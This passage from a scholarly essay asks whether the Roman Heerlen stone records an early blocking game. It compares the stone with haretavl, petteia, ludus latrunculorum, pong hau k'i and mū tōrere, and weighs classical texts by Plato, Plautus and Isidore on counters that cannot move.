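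None of these games combines unequal sides, two quarries and no captures, although each feature is recorded separately. The combination would not have been hard to think of, since somebody doubled the quarry in a related kind of game. The siege game is fox and geese with a second defender and a fortress, and the rest of its rules are the same. But this is not evidence that anyone in Roman Heerlen made the same change.

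The layout of the board is a better reason for the second piece. On the eleven-site haretavl board, every site has at least three lines, so it takes three hounds to trap a hare. The corners of the board that Crist's team prefers have only two lines, so two pursuers are enough, and a game of three against one would be too easy for the pursuers.

Suppose the three pursuers start along one short side, with a single quarry on the midpoint of the other, and the quarry moves first. It has to leave the midpoint. The pursuer on the opposite midpoint then crosses the central line to the point the quarry left, and on the next turn a second pursuer fills the midpoint behind it before the quarry can get there. With both midpoints occupied, the quarry can only move along one long side, and the pursuers can trap it in at most three more moves, or five in total, however well it plays.

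Ajedrecista searched for a forced win with three pursuers against two quarry and failed to find one, which suggests that three may be too few. If so, four against two is the smallest game of this kind that looks both winnable and worth playing, and the departure from haretavl is less arbitrary than it seems. Someone who tried to play haretavl on the stone's lines would soon have wanted to change the number of pieces.

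The change also produces a different sort of game. In most of the blocked positions in Ludus Coriovalli, the smaller side's two pieces obstruct each other, which cannot happen with a lone hare. A haretavl player would know how to move and what to aim for, but would have to learn to keep the two pieces apart.

The comparison with haretavl doesn't explain why anyone would have cut a board like the one on the stone. A Roman who already knew haretavl could have drawn the eleven-site pattern, on which three hounds and a hare make a good game without adjustment. Haretavl does show that people in northern Europe played small blocking games and sometimes cut lasting boards for them. The only evidence for a game of four pieces against two is the stone itself and the simulations.

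## Whether older texts already describe winning by blocking

No written record of haretavl is older than about 1700, but Greek and Latin authors mention people or counters that cannot move in a board game as early as the fourth century BC. Crist and colleagues nevertheless write that "Blocking games are not described in texts from the Roman era." Whether they are right depends on how important blocking must be for a game to count as a blocking game.

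Blocking can be a tactic, when a player hems in a piece to capture it or keep it out of play. It can also be one of the ways to win, as in draughts, or the only aim, as in haretavl and other blocking games in the strict sense.

Passages by Plato, Plautus and Isidore of Seville come closest to describing a win by blocking, and Crist and colleagues discuss none of them. Other scholars have used these passages to work out how ancient games were played, but nobody seems to have compared them with the claim about the stone. The comparison here is therefore an interpretation of the texts, not an established view.

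### Games with captures

Plato calls the game *petteia*, which means playing with *pessoi*, or counters. Austin (1940), in *Greek Board Games*, argued that this was a general term, probably for war-like games without dice. The best known of them was polis, or "city". According to nunc.ch's *The polis*, the comic poet Cratinus joked about it around 430 BC, and the only technical description comes from Pollux, a Greek lexicographer of the second century AD. Each player had many counters of one colour, called dogs, on a board of squares. A player removed an enemy counter by trapping it between two of their own.

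Ludus latrunculorum, the Roman soldiers' game, had the same kind of capture. Locus Ludi's *Ludus Latrunculorum* (2022), a set of rules from a research project at the University of Fribourg, cites the poets Ovid and Martial for it. It also cites a letter from the 60s AD in which the philosopher Seneca remarks that nobody running home to a fire stops to study the board to see how a trapped counter can get out. A trapped counter evidently stayed on the board for a time and might escape.

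Players of both games must have hemmed in enemy pieces constantly, but leaving an opponent with no move is harder. A lone counter in the middle of the board has four neighbouring squares, and the enemy can usually capture it by occupying two opposite ones before all four are filled. A complete block needs counters that protect each other. Suppose White has two counters left, one in a corner and the other beside it on the edge, and Black holds the three remaining squares next to them. Neither white counter stands between two black ones, so Black captures nothing, yet White cannot move. Any such game needs a rule for what happens when a player cannot move.

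How often a player ran out of moves would have depended on how crowded the board was. Two late lexicons give polis sixty counters, and nunc.ch reports that some scholars put them on a board of 8 × 8 squares. That would leave only four squares empty, so a player could easily be blocked. But the figure of sixty is suspect, and even with sixty counters, an 11 × 12 grid like the one at Samos would have 72 free squares.

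### Plato's trapped players

Plato wrote the *Republic* at various times between the early 390s and the 350s BC. In Book 6 (487b–c), Adeimantus objects to Socrates' argument that philosophers have every virtue and should rule. He says that people unused to argument give way a little at each question, until their small concessions add up to a large contradiction. He compares them to weak petteia players facing strong ones. In Geoff Bakewell's translation, in Carè, Dasen and Schädler's *Back to the Game* (2021), the weak players "are trapped by clever pessos players in the end and cannot make a move".

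This sounds very much like a blocking game. The weaker player gradually loses ground and ends up stuck, and Adeimantus mentions no captured pieces. But he is comparing the player to people who run out of things to say, and mentioning captures would have added nothing to that comparison, so his silence about them is weak evidence that the game had none.

It isn't certain that the players in Plato's *Republic* have no legal move. In Benjamin Jowett's nineteenth-century translation they have "no piece to move", but in the version on nunc.ch they "no longer know what move to make". The Italian translation in Capra (2016), *Giocare alla città*, has the same meaning as the nunc.ch version. Players who don't know what move to make may still have legal moves, so they aren't necessarily blocked.

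The Greek, *ouk echousin hoti pherōsin*, allows either meaning. Plato uses the same construction for the debaters, who presumably could still speak but have no good answer, and this slightly favours the weaker reading. The preceding verb, *apokleiontai*, means "are shut in" or "are shut out", which favours the stronger one.

Plato doesn't name the game here, but Austin, Capra and Bakewell all connect the passage with polis. Plato had already punned on polis in Book 4, where Socrates says that a divided city is really many cities, "as they say in the game". Polybius, a Greek historian of the second century BC, similarly describes the Carthaginian general Hamilcar cutting off groups of rebel mercenaries, shutting them in like a good petteia player, and destroying them without a battle. Because the men who are shut in die, the comparison suits a game in which players hem pieces in and then remove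 them.

If the game was polis, shutting in the enemy was at most part of its aim. Austin describes the enemy as "blockaded until he is beaten", but doesn't specify whether the blockade itself or the captures that might follow brought defeat. Bakewell (2022), in *Plato Plays Polis*, says the object was to surround and capture the enemy's forces. Capra suggests that players may have tried to bring their own pieces to the far side of the board in close formation, which would make shutting in the enemy only a means.

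At most, Plato's passage reasonably supports the view that a player could lose by running out of moves in a game that also had captures. It would describe a strict blocking game only if Plato meant some other, unrecorded form of petteia.

### Plautus's ruined pimp

The Roman playwright Plautus wrote the comedy *Poenulus* ("The Little Carthaginian") around 190 BC. According to the summary at Perseus, an online library of classical texts, the pimp Lycus has bought girls who were stolen from Carthage as children. In Act 4, the slave Milphio is eager to ruin Lycus for tormenting Milphio's master. In the next scene, one of Lycus's slaves tells Milphio that the girls were born free. One of them then says that if Milphio's master takes the girls away, he will bring the pimp *ad incitas*.

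*Incitas* means "immovable", and the missing noun is probably *calces*, an old word for gaming counters. To bring someone *ad incitas* was to reduce them to counters that could not move, and so to ruin them. The reply in the play is that the pimp will be finished before he has moved a single counter (*calcem*). The audience was therefore meant to think of a board game, so the phrase had not yet become just another way of saying "bankrupt".

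This phrase is in one way better evidence for the history of blocking than Plato's passage. The word itself means that the counters cannot move, so it is harder to read it as describing a player who merely has no good move. The phrase also describes the player's whole position, since a single stuck counter would hardly ruin the pimp if he had others free to move.

Romans of Plautus's time therefore probably knew a game in which having no movable counters was disastrous. Being blocked may not have ended the game, since a player without a move might have had to pass while the opponent went on capturing. Plautus doesn't name the game or mention its other rules, so nobody can be sure it was ludus latrunculorum.

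### Isidore's immovable counters

Isidore, the bishop of Seville, wrote about immovable counters some eight centuries after Plautus, in his *Etymologies*, an encyclopedia built around the origins of words. According to the introduction to Isidore of Seville's *Etymologiae*, the work dates from the first quarter of the seventh century, more than a century after the western Roman Empire ended. Isidore left it unfinished, and his friend Braulio edited it after Isidore died in 636.

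Isidore sorts counters into three kinds in a short chapter on their movement (*Etymologiarum libri XX* 18.67). *Ordinarii* move in order, *vagi* move freely, and *inciti* cannot move at all ("qui moveri omnino non possunt, incitos dicunt"). He adds that *inciti* was also used of needy people with no hope of getting any further.

Scholars disagree about which game Isidore is describing. Austin took it to be tabula, a dice game like backgammon, which Isidore discusses in the same part of the book. An immovable counter would then be one that is temporarily stuck, perhaps because enemy counters hold the points ahead of it. Ulrich Schädler, who signed the German version of the Fribourg rules, *Ludus Latrunculorum* (2022), thinks the three terms seem to refer to ludus latrunculorum. In those rules the counters are *vagi* while the players are placing them, *ordinarii* once they can move, and *inciti*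 when they are trapped.

Plautus's phrase slightly supports Schädler's argument. Tabula developed from an older race game, XII scripta, by dropping one of its three tracks, so a word that was already proverbial around 190 BC probably didn't come from tabula. But Isidore could have applied an old word to a game of his own day, and the word could have come from some other game.

On either view, Isidore classifies counters but doesn't describe how anyone wins. A player with one immovable counter may have many others that can still move. Only his remark about needy people suggests ruin, and there he is explaining a figure of speech rather than a rule of the game.

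Austin found the same difficulty in an ancient Greek commentary on Plato's *Laws*, which mentions an immovable "sacred piece" in the game of five lines. Austin thought the game's rules could not be recovered, but argued that the piece could only have been stuck temporarily, because the Greeks had a proverb about moving it.

### How far Schädler treats a block as a win

The Fribourg rules give each player twenty counters on a board of 8 × 8 squares. The players first place the counters one at a time, then move them one square forwards, backwards or sideways. In one version, a trapped counter is turned over and comes off on the captor's next turn, unless its owner first frees it by trapping one of the two counters that hold it. This version also lets counters jump over a friendly counter. The other has no jumps, and trapped counters come off at once.

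In both versions, the object is to capture all but one of the opponent's counters or to block the opponent from moving. A block therefore ends the game, but the player who has captured more counters wins, even if the other player made the block.

Under Schädler's rules, blocking the opponent ends the game, but the player who has captured more counters wins. That is usually the player who did the blocking, but not always. Suppose White has nine counters packed three by three into a corner, and Black's last six stand along the two open sides. No white counter can move, and none can be captured, because each is backed by another white counter or by the edge. The game ends, and White wins despite being blocked, because White has lost eleven counters and Black fourteen.

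The ancient evidence for even that much is thin. The rules come with sources for the grid, the placing of the counters, the capture and the release of trapped counters, but none for how the game ends. According to the rules, nobody knows how the counters moved either. The *Laus Pisonis*, a first-century poem in praise of a skilled player, describes a victory in which the winner's hands rattle with captured pieces.

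Popular accounts often state the rules more confidently. Newcastle University's *How 3D printing revived Roman Britain's most popular board game* (2026) gives the goal as immobilising the opponent or capturing a special king piece, and cites no ancient text for either. Austin complained in 1940 that modern writers gave certain pieces special powers "without a shred of evidence". The article is more useful for its description of a board that archaeologists found in 2019 at Vindolanda, a Roman fort and settlement in northern England. The board lay beside a late third-century road, so people on the northern frontier may well have been playing ludus latrunculorum at about the time Crist's team thinks someone cut the Coriovallum stone.

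### Whether the paper's statement holds

| Author | Date | What cannot move | What the passage supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plato | 390s–350s BC | Weak players, shut in by strong ones | Possibly a way of losing, probably in a game with captures |
| Plautus | About 190 BC | The counters of a ruined man | Probably a way of losing |
| Polybius | Second century BC | Soldiers cut off and shut in | A tactic |
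| Seneca | 60s AD | A trapped counter that may escape | A tactic |
| Isidore | Early seventh century AD | Individual counters | A counter out of play |

Nobody in this debate defines a blocking game as any game with blocking tactics, a definition that would include chess and most other war games. Under that definition, Seneca's trapped counter would disprove the statement that Roman texts do not describe blocking games.

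The statement is less secure if a blocking game is any game a player can lose by having no legal move. Plato wrote before the Roman era and Isidore after it, so the case against the statement rests on Plautus. His phrase implies such a game but does not describe one, and a defender of the statement could fairly argue that an implication is not enough.

The statement is true in the strict sense, because none of these authors describes a game without captures in which blocking is the only aim. Crist and colleagues clearly mean this kind of game, since they chose their candidates by that goal. They are unlikely to have overlooked the Roman soldiers' game, because five of the seven published a chapter on simulating it in Pace, Penn and Schädler's *Games in the Ancient World* (2024).

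The absence of a description is weak evidence about whether Romans played blocking games. Locus Ludi's *Astragaloi*, a page of playable ancient games, calls ludus latrunculorum the only Roman strategic board game with surviving information. This is slightly overstated, since Ovid also mentions a small alignment game with three counters a side. Still, Roman authors wrote about very few games, and Austin's remark that no Greek or Roman game seems to have been a hunt rests on the same limited evidence.

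The idea that a player can be ruined by having no move is much older than the stone. By the paper's dating, Plautus's play is about 440 to 665 years older, and if Plato meant that the players literally could not move, the idea is at least six centuries older. The stone could still be the earliest evidence of a game in which blocking the opponent was the only aim. Someone who knew ludus latrunculorum would have needed to change little to invent such a game. The board that Crist's team prefers offers few chances to trap a counter between two others, so a game on it would naturally have ended when a player ran out of moves.

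## What the stone changes in the history of game genres

Historians usually sort board games into a few large genres, and pure blocking has never had a settled place among them. The best-known scheme is Harold Murray's. His *A History of Board-Games Other Than Chess* (1951) has separate chapters on alignment games, war games, hunt games, race games and mancala, in which players sow seeds or pebbles around rows of holes. Murray classed "blockade games" as a kind of war game, the eighth of ten, according to 高橋 (Takahashi) in *伝統的ボードゲームの分類*, a Japanese article that compares such schemes and proposes a new one.

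### Where a blocking game belongs

Murray's division works for pong hau k'i and fox and geese. Haretavl is harder to place because it has unequal sides, like a hunt game, but no captures. Murray seems not to have known it. Michaelsen searched the standard histories and found that neither Murray nor Willard Fiske, an American scholar who wrote a book on chess in Iceland, mentions a game in which three pieces try to catch one.

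Murray did include what may be a close relative, a hunt game between men and tigers played by the Rongmei Naga of north-east India. Takahashi considers its board very similar to the haretavl board but doesn't give the number of pieces, so this need not contradict Michaelsen. Still, an archaeologist who consulted Murray about a haretavl board, such as those from Riga, would not have found the game there.

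Takahashi sorts more than a thousand games by what the players are trying to achieve. He classes pong hau k'i and mū tōrere, a Māori game from New Zealand, as "surrounding games", a class with only about ten members. Games with unequal sides are in a separate class, "compound games", because their players have different aims. Within that class, Takahashi separates games in which the hunted piece tries to reach a goal from games in which it only tries to survive.

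That separation would split haretavl in two. The version from Thy, in which the hounds cannot retreat and the hare can get past them, would be in one group, and versions with free movement would be in another, with the Italian bear game and Ludus Coriovalli. A single rule that most of the Danish sources don't mention would decide a game's group. Takahashi also describes the bear game as "said to be" ancient Roman, without giving a source.

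Ludii can attach several labels to one game, such as "Board, War, Leaping, Lines" for kharbaga, a game from northern and western Africa. It also describes each game as a list of ludemes, which are parts of a game that people can pass on and change separately. *The Ludii Games Database* (Crist, Stephenson and colleagues, 2024) prints the list for tic-tac-toe, which takes about a dozen lines, including the rule that a player wins by getting three in a row.

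Three men's morris, an alignment game, becomes a blocking game if players replace the goal of lining up three pieces with a rule that a player who cannot move loses. The board, pieces and moves stay the same. Genres that Murray treats in separate chapters can differ by only one rule, so two games of the same genre need not have a common ancestor.

### The order of the European evidence

The main dated evidence for these genres in Europe is of several kinds. If the sandstone plates from Augst were game boards, they would come just before the stone.

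| Date | Evidence | Genre | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| About AD 1 | A poem by Ovid | Alignment | A mention of a game with three counters a side |
| AD 139–163 | Corbridge, England | Alignment | Board |
| c. AD 250–476 | Coriovallum stone | Probably blocking, with unequal sides | Board and wear |
| Before about AD 400 | Vimose, Denmark | Possibly tafl | Fragments of a board |
| Tenth or eleventh century | Dublin | Probably blocking, with unequal sides | Board |
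| 1283 | Alfonso X of Castile's book of games | Hunt with captures | Rules |
| 1461–83 | Household accounts of Edward IV of England | Probably hunt with captures | Purchase of two foxes and 46 hounds |
| 1802 | Danish dictionary | Blocking, with unequal sides | Name and aim |

Tafl is a northern European family of games in which a king and a few defenders try to escape from a larger force of attackers. Players capture a piece by trapping it between two of their own. The Vimose fragments are doubtful evidence of early tafl, because they could also come from a board for ludus latrunculorum. Sets with a distinct king are much better evidence, and they are securely attested by the Viking Age.

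Alignment games are the only genre here that was certainly present in the Roman world. Many books date them much earlier. Michaelsen thinks that nine men's morris is probably at least 4,000 years old. A common argument for an early date is that the temple of Seti I at Qurna, in Egypt, has merels boards cut into its roof. Writers since 1909 have used these carvings to date nine men's morris, mancala and alquerque, a forerunner of draughts, to the second millennium BC. But Crist and colleagues point out in their article on the database that the boards are next to graffiti with Christian imagery.

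It was a mistake to date the Qurna carvings by the age of the building. The date of the Heerlen stone has a similar weakness because it depends on when people there usually recut old masonry.

If the date and the identification are right, the stone may change the history of games with unequal sides more than the history of blocking games. Blocking was already known from Plautus, who joked about a man ruined by counters that could not move. The well-documented Greek and Roman games all have equal sides, but the nine configurations that matched the stone's wear all have unequal ones. The stone would therefore place games with unequal sides in a Roman province at about the time of the first possible tafl board, and perhaps earlier.

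Unequal sides are no better established than blocking, however, since most of the candidates probably had them to begin with.

### Whether blocking came before the hunt with captures

The hare in Alfonso's book can capture its pursuers by jumping over them, while the hare in haretavl cannot capture. In principle, either game could have come from the other. Players of haretavl could have let the hare capture, which would have required more pursuers to replace the losses and a larger board to hold them. Or players of Alfonso's game who found the captures tiresome could have dropped them and managed with three or four hounds.

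Players simplify games as well as add to them, so the simpler game did not necessarily come first. There is one proposed case of a blocking game gaining captures. Takahashi thinks that the Chinese game xi gua qi, in which players surround and remove each other's pieces, arose when somebody misunderstood or deliberately changed the rules of the European bear game. No dated evidence supports this, and the bear game could instead have come from xi gua qi.

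Even without the stone, the dates suggest that blocking games are older than hunt games with captures. The Dublin board is two to four centuries older than Alfonso's book, and the Heerlen stone would be eight to ten centuries older. But this compares objects with written rules. In written descriptions alone, the order is reversed, with the hunt with captures appearing in 1283 and haretavl not until 1802, or about 1700 at the earliest. Alfonso's scribes recorded his game, while haretavl was played mostly by children and country people, whose games few people wrote down.

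To show that blocking games came before hunts with captures, historians would need evidence that could have revealed an early hunt with captures but did not. Boards alone won't provide it, because Alfonso's hare game uses the same board of 25 sites as alquerque, in which both players have equal forces. A complete set of pieces would be more useful. One odd piece buried with a dozen identical ones would suggest a hunt with captures, while one odd piece with three identical ones would suggest a blocking game like haretavl. The stone was found without any pieces. It could show that people played a blocking game by late Roman times, but it cannot show that they had no hunts with captures.

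### Contact with Scandinavia

In *How a Belgian researcher reconstructed a nearly 1.800-year-old Roman board game*, Éric Piette notes that the rules of the Scandinavian games date from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and takes their resemblance to the stone as a sign of early cultural influence between the two regions. The article adds that this would fit the late Roman Empire, which was increasingly mixing with other peoples and cultures.

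The match in rules is poor evidence for this, because most of the candidate rules came from haretavl. The match in pattern doesn't depend on which rules were chosen, but it is loose. The stone and the haretavl boards share a rectangular outline with diagonals, but nobody has reported the stone's exact pattern from Scandinavia.

Contact is still plausible. Tafl players capture the same way Roman players of ludus latrunculorum did, and Takahashi reports that some researchers therefore derive tafl from a Greek or Roman game. Takahashi is less convinced, because a king in the middle surrounded by attackers is found only in the north. But if a method of capture could travel from the empire to Scandinavia, a small blocking game could have too. The game could equally have travelled south with people from beyond the frontier, and nothing on the stone shows which direction it took.

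Continuous play from Roman Heerlen to nineteenth-century Denmark would have to last about 1,500 years. That is a long time, but Michaelsen's history of haretavl already includes a gap in the evidence of at least four centuries, between the Riga boards and the first Danish dictionary that may mention the game. Few would doubt the connection there, because the boards are identical. The gap between Heerlen and Dublin is four to nine centuries, and the boards differ.

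### The same idea more than once

Board games can be good evidence of cultural contact. In *Philippine Sungka and Cultural Contact in Southeast Asia*, de Voogt (2010) argues that a game's rules, board, pieces and setting are so complex together that the same combination is unlikely to arise independently in two places. The argument works well for mancala, the subject of that article, which has many holes and elaborate rules for sowing, but at Heerlen only the board survives.

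Ludus Coriovalli is also a much simpler game. Many simple games have the same rules but are so far apart in place or time that transmission seems implausible. Crist and colleagues accept that people may have invented these games separately, so Ludii lists them as different games. But a separate entry doesn't imply a separate origin. The database also separates medieval European chess from shatranj, the Asian game it came from, because the two later had different histories.

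A game without dice on a board of about ten sites has few possible goals. Players can try to get their pieces in a row, take the opponent's pieces, reach a particular place or leave the opponent unable to move. Players could discover the last goal by accident. If six pieces share ten sites for long enough, someone may be unable to move, and the players have to decide what happens next. Students in Tsilogiannis and colleagues' study decided that being stuck should count as a loss.

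A shared aim is therefore weak evidence of contact, and shared details that the game doesn't need are stronger evidence. In Europe, one such detail is the hare, which gives its name to blocking games in Denmark, Estonia, Greece and Spain. Véronique Dasen told Science News that the names of these games in several languages compare them to hunting. A hunt is an obvious theme when several pieces chase one, but the quarry could have been any animal, and in Italy it is a bear. The use of the hare in several countries is modest evidence of a common European tradition, which might also include Alfonso's game. This evidence can't be applied to the stone because the ancient name of its game is lost.

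### Pong hau k'i

Pong hau k'i, which people have played across Asia under many names, is a stronger case of a shared detail. *Horseshoe*, on games.porg.es, lists several names that refer to the missing side of the board. The Korean name means "well game" and the Malaysian one "bad well". The Thai name describes a tiger falling into a bucket, and the Cambodian one a tiger falling into a well. Mongolian players put a circle on the missing side and call it the well. The game doesn't need anything there, so people in these countries probably learned it from one another or from a common source.

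Ludii's *Evidence for Pong Hau K'i* contains only one item that could help date the game, a description from Guangdong, in southern China, that the American ethnographer Stewart Culin published in 1895. Culin also described the Korean form, in which players could either start with their stones on the board or place them one at a time.

The French mathematician Édouard Lucas, who died in 1891, had already described the horseshoe, which is the same game with the pieces placed in turn. The game was therefore recorded in France before it was recorded in China, but hardly anyone would conclude that the French invented it. The order of the records depends on when a European mathematician and an American ethnographer happened to take an interest.

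### Mū tōrere

Mū tōrere also has equal sides and no captures. Elsdon Best gives the fullest early account in *Games and Pastimes of the Maori* (1925). The board is a star with eight points around a centre called the *putahi*. Each player has four pieces, which start on four neighbouring points, so only the centre is empty. The players take turns moving a piece to the empty site, either between neighbouring points or between a point and the centre. A player who cannot move loses.

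In mū tōrere, a player is blocked when the empty site is one of the eight points and the opponent holds the centre and both points next to the empty one. There are eight choices for the empty point and five for the opponent's fourth piece, so each player is blocked in 40 of the 630 possible placements. The first player could block the opponent on the first move by moving either of the two middle pieces in their row of four to the centre, so a special rule forbids this. With this rule, the game is a draw under best play, according to games.porg.es' *Mū Tōrere*.

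Best got the rules from Tuta Nihoniho, a member of the Ngāti Porou people. In 1912 Mohi Turei, a very old man of the same people, said that mū tōrere was the game's old name and quoted a saying that used the name. Ludii's *Evidence for Mu Torere* lists only one item, dated 1912. Best first described the game in print in 1917, and a photograph of a couple playing it dates from about 1910.

It is uncertain whether people played mū tōrere before Europeans arrived. Best found no trace of it outside the East Cape district, and thought an old game would have spread further. Māori players had taken up European draughts by 1814, when one player's skill surprised a British traveller on a voyage from Sydney. Some people in the district told Best that mū tōrere was older than European contact, while others said whalers had brought it. Best was inclined to doubt that the game was old but left the question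 open, partly because a game derived from draughts would probably have kept the chequered board and the captures.

If mū tōrere is an old Māori game, it is good evidence that people can invent blocking games independently, since there is no sign of any link with Europe or with the Asian games. If whalers brought it, nobody seems to have recorded the game elsewhere, and Takahashi knows of no other game played in the same way. A third possibility is that somebody in the East Cape district saw draughts, in which a player without a move loses, and made a new game out of that rule. The game would then be a product of both contact and invention, and other games may have equally mixed histories.

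### What the dates mean for a worldwide claim

The earliest secure dates for these two games are 1895 and 1912, or slightly before 1891 if Lucas's horseshoe counts as pong hau k'i. The Heerlen stone is well over a thousand years older if the team's date is right, so neither game disproves the claim that the stone is the earliest known blocking game.

They don't do much to support it either. The dates are when the games were written down, and both games may be much older. Takahashi points out that most traditional games are known only from nineteenth- and twentieth-century descriptions, by which time outside influence had often reached the players. If haretavl were also dated by written descriptions, it would date from the Danish dictionaries. It seems older because archaeologists have dug up medieval boards in Dublin and Riga. A similar find in China, or a mention in an old text in Chinese,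 Korean or another Asian language, could move the date of pong hau k'i back by centuries.

### Why the gaps are so long

Pong hau k'i and mū tōrere leave little behind. Children can draw the pong hau k'i board in the dirt with a finger and play with shells or bottle caps. Māori players scratched the mū tōrere board on the ground with a pointed stick, or marked it on a plank or a piece of tōtara bark. Crist and colleagues add that people elsewhere have used sticks and dried animal droppings as pieces. An archaeologist would be unlikely to find or recognise any of this.

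The known haretavl boards allow a rough estimate of how often such a game leaves a trace. Two boards, from Dublin and Riga, have been found from the nine centuries between about 1000 and 1900, or one for every 450 years. If finds occur at random at that rate, the chance of finding nothing from a period of *t* years is *e*^(−*t*/450).

| Gap between Heerlen and Dublin | Chance of no find if people played throughout |
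|---|---|
| 424 years (476 to 900) | 39% |
| 850 years (250 to 1100) | 15% |

Two finds are far too few for a reliable rate, and conditions before 1000 were different. By this estimate, a period without finds is certain if people stopped playing and others later invented the game again, but still fairly likely if people never stopped. The gap is therefore only weak evidence for repeated invention. It favours that explanation by a factor of between about two and a half and seven, which a single new board could overturn. Dasen's comment in Science News is consistent with both explanations: "Games can go on for centuries, and sometimes they appear and then disappear."

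A find from between 500 and 900 with the stone's pattern would support the idea that play was continuous, especially if it came from between Heerlen and Scandinavia. A find with the common eleven-site pattern would extend the history of haretavl without connecting it to the stone.

### Looking again at Roman graffiti

Dasen, who led a research project on ancient Greek and Roman play, wants archaeologists to reconsider Roman graffiti, which may already include such finds. Jacqueline Meier, an anthropologist at the University of North Florida, told Science News that researchers could say more about the game's place in social life if they knew the stone's context and pieces. Graffiti would help with context because a carving on a step or in a bathhouse shows where people gathered, even when its date is uncertain.

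Romans could also have played a good blocking game on the spoked wheels in their pavements, if both players had the same number of pieces. The wheels make poor boards for a bear game, but they have the same nine sites as a mū tōrere board, connected in the same way, and two careful players of mū tōrere can continue indefinitely.

They could also have played for three in a row. Takahashi reports that people in Kenya play shisima, an alignment game, on a board of the same shape. Shisima appears to be the kind of game that Ulrich Schädler could not find anywhere when he questioned whether round merels had existed. Its existence doesn't show that the Romans played round merels, but it removes one of the objections to the idea.

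The Māori and Kenyan games are not evidence of how Romans used wheels, and a throwing game or a lucky symbol remains a better explanation for many of them. Wear could help to distinguish these uses. Sliding counters should smooth the stone beside the rim and spokes, thrown discs would leave scattered marks between them, and a symbol need not show any wear from play. Feet have worn most pavements too heavily for this test, so it would be best to start with small wheels on benches, ledges and loose stones.
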